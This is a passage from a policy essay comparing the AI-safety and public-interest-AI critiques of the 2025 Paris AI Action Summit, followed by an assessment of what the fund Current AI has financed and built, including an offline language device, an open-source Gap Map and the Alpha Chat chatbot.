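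MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, was delighted. He argued that politicians had adopted the vague term "AI safety" to humour people who feared extinction, and that this speculative fear distracted from real dangers. He wanted testing institutes to focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and bias. He therefore approved when Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute shortly after the summit.

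MacCarthy's argument is less favourable to Paris than its title suggests. The Paris statement mentions only one of the risks he calls real, disinformation, although Bletchley had covered most of them. It also omits extinction. MacCarthy disagrees with Tegmark about loss of control, but by MacCarthy's own standard the governments in Paris should have done more about misuse. He still wished that the United States and Britain had signed, because that would have confirmed that existential risk was declining as a subject for diplomats.

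Safety advocates also disagreed about Britain's refusal. Some were proud of it, but Ó hÉigeartaigh suspected that British ministers just did not want to annoy the Americans.

### Did the theme leave corporate power alone?

Other critics liked the idea of public-interest AI but thought Paris had made too little of it. One of them, Abeba Birhane, who runs the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, sat on a panel about public-interest AI, Tisné's own theme. In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, published afterwards, she called the summit a step in the right direction because it brought in a wider range of people and chose timely subjects. But she saw hardly any discussion of market concentration, state surveillance or military AI.

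Birhane thinks people use "public interest AI" for three overlapping kinds of project. The first gives universities and charities the means to copy what industry does, for instance by training a language model for a European language. The second applies AI to social problems such as poverty. The third is meant to make existing systems fairer, often with better data. She dislikes the assumption in all three that the public needs more AI.

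Birhane's example of health data directly challenges Tisné, who regards the shortage of good data as the main obstacle to useful medical AI. She argues that a large, accurate and representative set of health records could bring huge profits to a technology company and nothing to patients. Whoever has the most computing power can usually get the most out of a shared dataset. The press kit allowed for "controlled access" to some of the platform's resources, which is a partial answer. A trustee could then give a university hospital access to the records and refuse it to an advertising company. Whether that protects patients depends on the rules and on who enforces them, and neither is settled in the summit's documents.

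She would rather fund independent audits, investigative journalism, databases of AI incidents and public records of what governments buy. She also wants to support trade unions, lawsuits and tools that help people resist AI, such as software artists can use to protect their work from being copied in training. Tisné would accept part of this list, since he had called for audits of models and datasets before the summit, and the signatories included audits in the platform's work. They differ more over resistance, because he wants to build alternatives and she also wants people to be able to refuse the technology.

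Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute in New York, attended as delegates. They said they strongly supported France's effort to build a decentralised and open public-interest AI ecosystem, but warned that it would fail unless governments were equally committed to tackling a market "rigged in favour of a few tech giants". The criticism came from allies. The Centre for Communication Governance credits Tisné with helping to set up AI Now, and Omidyar Network has funded it.

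The summit's documents give the warning some support. The press kit named concentration as one of three problems, and the statement lists "avoiding market concentration" among its priorities, but no action follows from that priority. A fund can pay for a rival to a dominant product, but only governments can block a merger or force a company to share its infrastructure.

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, Müller and Spielkamp reached a similar verdict in *AI Action Summit in Paris*. They welcomed Current AI as a sign that some of the money was going to the right place, but objected to the rest, which they thought would go into ever larger models that use more energy and strengthen the same companies. The €109 billion that Macron announced was more than 250 times the $400 million behind Current AI. The first sum is commercial investment and the second is mostly for grants,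 but the comparison shows how small Tisné's project was beside the summit's main business.

People at the summit kept using the term "public interest AI", but its meaning was vague. Right after the summit, Birhane, Kak and two other guests recorded a live episode of Computer Says Maybe, partly to work out what people had meant by it.

### Conflict or competition for attention?

The two groups of critics often treat each other as rivals. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in 1953 to defend their product. The cigarette makers asked for endless research into a known harm, and he argues that AI companies crowd out regulation with talk of possible future harms. Brauner and Chan, who had gathered signatures for the 2023 statement on extinction risk, had already answered a version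 of this charge in TIME. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, they wrote that most of the signatories were academics who did not work for the industry, and that work on AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction.

A company may exaggerate a danger because this makes its product look impressive, and the danger may still be real. In its *Position Paper*, AlgorithmWatch itself takes long-term risks seriously and objects only to giving superintelligence an outsized share of attention. In Crawford's account of how the summit ended, the public-interest camp supported safety and oversight along with shared data, and its opponents wanted expansion without guard rails.

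But competition for attention does harm, as the hotel meetings showed. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the two causes should have separate forums. He expected a summit that covered everything to produce weak results on every topic, and he thought the United States would accept a narrow agreement on the most advanced models more readily than a broad one.

By late 2026, loss of control over AI was again a top-level political issue. On 29 November, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, though this remained "highly uncertain", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The next day Burnham, the prime minister, promised to put AI safety at the top of Britain's G20 agenda in 2027 and to seek a "Manchester Compact". Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026)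 argued that the compact would need American and Chinese support.

Burnham's plan shows where the agendas overlap. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails, including openness about risks, quick reporting of incidents and checks by independent experts. Birhane had asked for incident databases and independent audits in 2025. One law could serve both agendas, but an auditor who looks for discrimination in a welfare system needs different skills from one who tests whether a model can help make a virus, and governments would still have to decide how many of each to hire. Breese (2026), in *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*, found British legislators caught between the same two aims of preventing a future catastrophe and dealing with present harm.

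The public-interest and safety agendas conflict over access to the most capable models. Burnham told the committee that developers should work out "how we concentrate these models in the hands of good actors". The Paris signatories favoured open models, as Tisné does. Burnham need not object to open models that are small and specialised. But for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, a government has to choose between wide access and tight control, and tight control would leave more power with the few companies that Tisné and his critics both distrust.

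## What Current AI has funded and built

Current AI is Tisné's practical answer to that concentration of power. It launched on 11 February 2025 with $400 million in commitments and planned to raise $2.5 billion in total over five years. By the end of July 2026 it had announced $3.2 million in grants and had worked with partners on a handheld device, a map of open-source AI and a chatbot.

### The launch terms

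Current AI's launch release, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), listed seven core partners: the French government, AI Collaborative, Google, Salesforce, and the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. France put in €100 million, according to The Next Web, or about a quarter of the total at the exchange rate of the time. The release gave no breakdown for the others.

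Accounts of the launch differ on three points, the first of which is the currency of the total. Current AI and the MacArthur Foundation both gave it in dollars, so anyone who gives it in euros has probably confused it with the French share. The error is small, since a euro was then worth about $1.04.

A more important disagreement is whether the money is an endowment, which a foundation invests in order to spend the income. Current AI and the MacArthur Foundation called it an "initial $400 million investment", not an endowment, and The Next Web wrote of "total commitments", so it is safest to treat the sum as pledges. Spending 5% of a $400 million endowment each year would provide $20 million a year, whereas donors paying the same sum over five years would provide $80 million a year.

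The number of governments also varies between copies of Current AI's release, from eight in the one the MacArthur Foundation posted to ten in the one Current AI sent out through PR Newswire. The list at the end of the MacArthur copy has nine: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. The count of eight probably leaves out France. The note to the Paris statement also lists nine, but with India in place of Switzerland, so the two lists together name ten. None of these documents shows that any government other than France promised a particular sum.

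Eleven technology executives and investors signed an open letter of support. (The Fortune headline that Tisné shared gave the number as ten, but Current AI listed eleven names.) The signatories included Reid Hoffman, Arthur Mensch of the French model developer Mistral, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and Fidji Simo, who then ran Instacart and sat on OpenAI's board. Signing did not require them to contribute money, and companies such as Mistral and Hugging Face could benefit from a fund for open AI.

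The $400 million was 16% of the five-year target of $2.5 billion. In July 2026, with more than a quarter of the five years gone, The Next Web still put the total at just over $400 million. It also reported that Current AI aimed to "mobilise" the $2.5 billion, whereas in 2025 the organisation had promised to "raise" it. Funders often count money that others spend alongside them as mobilised, so the new wording may describe an easier target.

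### A slow first year

Current AI spent most of 2025 setting itself up. It announced an interim committee on 13 May, deepened its partnership with Morocco at a conference in Rabat in early July, and advertised for its first chief executive on 16 July. Ayah Bdeir started in the role in January 2026, eleven months after Current AI's launch.

In a Delhi session that February, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Inclusive AI* (2026), Bdeir described how Current AI works. The organisation and a partner look for a technological gap that matters to both, build something to fill it, and release the result for anyone to use. A separate fund gives grants to people already doing such work, so grants are only part of what Current AI spends.

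### The offline device

Current AI's first joint project was with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology unit. Bhashini started in 2023 and had to send translators out to collect text and speech, because many Indian languages had too little digital material to train a model. By February 2026 its systems were handling about 15 million requests a day on 200 GPUs.

Engineers from Bhashini and Current AI built a prototype in five or six weeks and showed it in Delhi on 20 February. The device, called Suno Sutra, fits in a pocket and runs AI in 22 Indian languages without an internet connection. The main demonstration was an application for people with impaired vision, which works in five steps:

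1. The user takes a picture and asks a question about it aloud, for instance in Hindi.
2. A speech recognition model turns the question into Hindi text.
3. A translation model turns the Hindi into English.
4. A language model uses the English question and the picture to write an answer in English.
5. The translation model turns the answer into Hindi, and a speech model reads it out.

On stage, the device correctly named three brands of chocolate bar on a table. To fit all the models on the device, Bhashini's engineers had quantised them, meaning they stored the numbers inside each model less precisely. This usually makes models somewhat less accurate. Shalindra Pal Singh, a general manager at Bhashini, said theirs had lost no accuracy, but gave no test results.

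The question passes through a chain of models in five stages: recognition, translation, answering, translation back and speech. If each stage were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, the user would get a correct answer about 77% of the time.

Using English as the intermediate language also limits how local the answers can be. Abhishek Singh, who organised the Delhi summit, told the same session about a film in which a young woman in Jharkhand labels pictures for an American firm. She marks a worm as harmless because in her local forest it eats only dying leaves, but her manager tells her it is obviously a pest. A language model trained on the manager's labels would describe the worm as a pest in all 22 languages.

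Bdeir started with hardware because she thinks companies that control a device can make everyone who builds on it dependent on them, as Apple did with the iPhone. Suno Sutra's design is open for others to use, and Bhashini provided $110,000 for a competition to develop it further. The prototype still ran on a processor from the American chip company NVIDIA, but Andrew Tergis, the prototype's lead engineer, said the software could run on other processors.

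### The first grants

In June 2026 Current AI gave its first grants, totalling $3.2 million, to four organisations in Kenya, Lebanon and the Brazilian Amazon. The projects include datasets for more than 50 African languages, tools for auditing AI systems, and offline tools that keep Indigenous people's data inside their territory.

These grants come to 0.8% of the $400 million in pledges and 0.13% of the $2.5 billion target. Other funders have moved faster. The OpenAI Foundation announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits in *Supporting Communities* (2026), its second round of that size in two years. Humanity AI, an American coalition that shares some of Current AI's funders, gave more than $18 million, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. One of its awards, $3 million for a project to give communities a voice in how AI develops,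 was almost as large as Current AI's whole first round.

The comparison is a little unfair, because Current AI also pays engineers and was still looking for a chief executive a year earlier. Its average grant was $800,000, compared with about $307,000 for the OpenAI Foundation, so each recipient may be able to do more. But there seem to be no public figures for how much the donors have paid in, what the device and the chatbot cost, or how much of the $3.2 million has reached the four organisations. The 0.8% therefore measures only announced grants, and total spending must be higher.

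The Amazon project, which exists to stop data from leaving, also conflicts with Current AI's promise at the launch to widen access to data. Bdeir has a good reason for supporting the project. She said that for some Indigenous languages, developers train models on missionaries' translations of the Bible before the communities have agreed. She also admitted that no grantee had fully worked out who owns the data.

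In Delhi, Tisné asked Anne Bouverot whether communities should benefit in return for sharing their data. She suggested that living artists could have a right to refuse while historical material stayed available for training, but said she was not sure beyond that. He then asked how to combine open software with tighter control over data. Using health records as an example, she said a trusted third party should hold them and decide who may use them.

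### How the Gap Map works

At the start of July 2026, Current AI published the Open Source AI Gap Map, a catalogue of the parts someone could use to build an open AI system. It is meant to show which parts are missing, so that developers and donors can decide what to work on.

Current AI's researchers began with 24,626 projects. In a description reprinted by the research blog beSpacific, they set out three questions for grading a product: how open it is, how good it is and how many people use it. The remedy can depend on the answers. A speech recognition tool that is open and accurate but little used may need better documentation, while a good tool with a restrictive licence may need an open replacement.

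Willison (2026) reported in *Open Source AI Gap Map* that the first version of the map covers 421 products from 228 organisations. The products are 266 software tools, 85 models, 50 datasets and 20 hardware projects. The map sorts them into 14 categories and three layers: infrastructure, the components of models, and the products people use. The categories come from the Columbia Convening on Openness in AI, a 2024 meeting of open-source specialists.

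The 421 products are 1.7% of the projects that Current AI found. Researchers have not yet studied and scored the rest, so an apparent gap may just be an area they have not reached. The small number of datasets fits Tisné's view that data is the bottleneck but does not prove it, since one large dataset can be worth more than dozens of small ones.

Current AI also chose not to compare open products with closed ones, according to the extract in The Living Library, a digest of work on governance. A health ministry can therefore use the map to find an open translation model, but not to judge whether it is good enough to replace the commercial one the ministry already pays for. Most buyers need that comparison. Willison, a programmer who writes widely about AI tools, was more excited by the underlying data than by the map. Current AI released the data under a licence that lets anyone reuse and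 correct it, and the data may prove more useful than the map.

### How Alpha Chat works

Later in July, Current AI launched an experimental chatbot, Alpha Chat, in Geneva. Ten organisations, including Hugging Face, Mozilla and the MIT Media Lab, built it in seven weeks. Each contributed something it already had, such as a model, safety tools or computing power. Alpha Chat is the first product of AI Potluck, a 12-month project to assemble an easy-to-use AI product entirely from open-source parts.

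Current AI's new chatbot runs on Apertus, a fully open model that two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre developed. According to EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*, Current AI picked it after an independent evaluation of open-weight models. The criteria were the origin of the data, openness, governance and ability in many languages. They did not include general reasoning or coding ability, so people who want the most capable open chatbot will probably look elsewhere.

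Alpha Chat differs from commercial chatbots mainly in how it treats users. It does not present itself as a person or try to prolong the conversation. It shows users how much time and energy they have spent and lets them delete all their data with one click. A "transparent view" lists each tool the system uses during a chat, such as a search tool, but it cannot show why the model wrote a particular sentence.

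The developers have since introduced a second version in AI Potluck's *Make AI Yours*, with the slogan "Your language. Your data. Your rules." The project shows that the parts work together, which Bdeir called "proof that we can do ambitious things". But no reliable count of Alpha Chat's users is available, so it is unclear whether many people want it.

### The record against the launch priorities

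Current AI set three priorities at its launch. The table compares them with its work since.

| Priority | Aim in 2025 | Work since |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Access to local datasets, especially in media, health care and education | Grants for African language datasets and for local control of Amazonian data |
| Openness | Open standards and tools | Suno Sutra, the Gap Map, Alpha Chat |
| Accountability | Transparency, audits and public engagement | A grant for audit tools, and the transparent view in Alpha Chat |

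Current AI's work on openness has produced the most, partly because engineers can assemble open parts in weeks. Its work on data consists mostly of language projects. None of the grants that The Next Web described is for health care, although Tisné's favourite example of public-interest AI is a cure for breast cancer. Health records need stronger safeguards than language data, so health projects were likely to take longer.

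Current AI has done the least on accountability. It also promised systems to measure AI's effects on society and the environment, and the closest it has come so far is Alpha Chat's display of energy use. It is still unclear whether any of this work has benefited the people it is meant for. The African datasets, for instance, could fairly be judged by whether developers train models on them and whether speakers of those languages then get better answers.

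### Is it too small to matter?

The pledges equal about 0.35% of the €109 billion Macron announced at the summit. If Current AI raised its full $2.5 billion, it would have $500 million a year. The largest American technology companies planned to spend up to $320 billion in 2025, more than 600 times as much.

Bdeir has given two incompatible answers to this objection. In February 2026 she said of the dominant companies' scale and ambition that "if we don't match it, we don't really have a chance". In July, when a journalist asked whether $3.2 million could make a difference, she replied, "Scale is not always the measure. That is the Big Tech paradigm."

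Her second answer has some support. In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center concluded that alternatives do not have to match the most advanced models. They interviewed 36 people who build or study such alternatives, a group likely to be optimistic, but they also listed nearly 30 working systems, institutions and standards. They found two exceptions, chip manufacturing and training the largest models, which both remain concentrated.

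Those exceptions matter because Current AI wants an open stack "from chips to apps", in The Next Web's words. A few hundred thousand dollars can pay for a good dataset in a neglected language that no company would bother to collect, but not for a chip factory. The objection is therefore weak against the grants but strong against the ambition to build a public alternative to the whole industry. Current AI partly gets round this by relying on other organisations' work. The Swiss consortium had already paid to train Apertus, and Current AI has agreed to build a shared stack for Japanese and for neglected communities in poorer countries with Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that had supported it since the launch.

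### Can Google fund an alternative to Google?

Google and Salesforce sell AI products, and both fund Current AI, which wants to give people a free alternative to such products. Bdeir replies that the backers are "not investors, they're funders", meaning they expect no financial return. This rules out one kind of influence, but a donor can also influence an organisation by deciding whether to give again, and Current AI still has about $2.1 billion to raise.

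She still criticises the industry despite the funding. She told an interviewer that large technology companies build multilingual models "to expand their market, regardless of consent or context", a description that fairly applies to part of Google's business. Current AI also gets money from the French government, so it does not depend on companies alone.

Current AI's projects may pose little threat to Google. A chatbot that runs on Apertus is unlikely to take many customers from Gemini, and better datasets in African languages, if they are open, could help Google as much as anyone. A project that threatened Google's business, such as research to support a competition case against it, would be a harder test. Kak and Myers West warned in Paris that public-interest AI would fail without action on market power, and none of Current AI's announced projects addresses market power.
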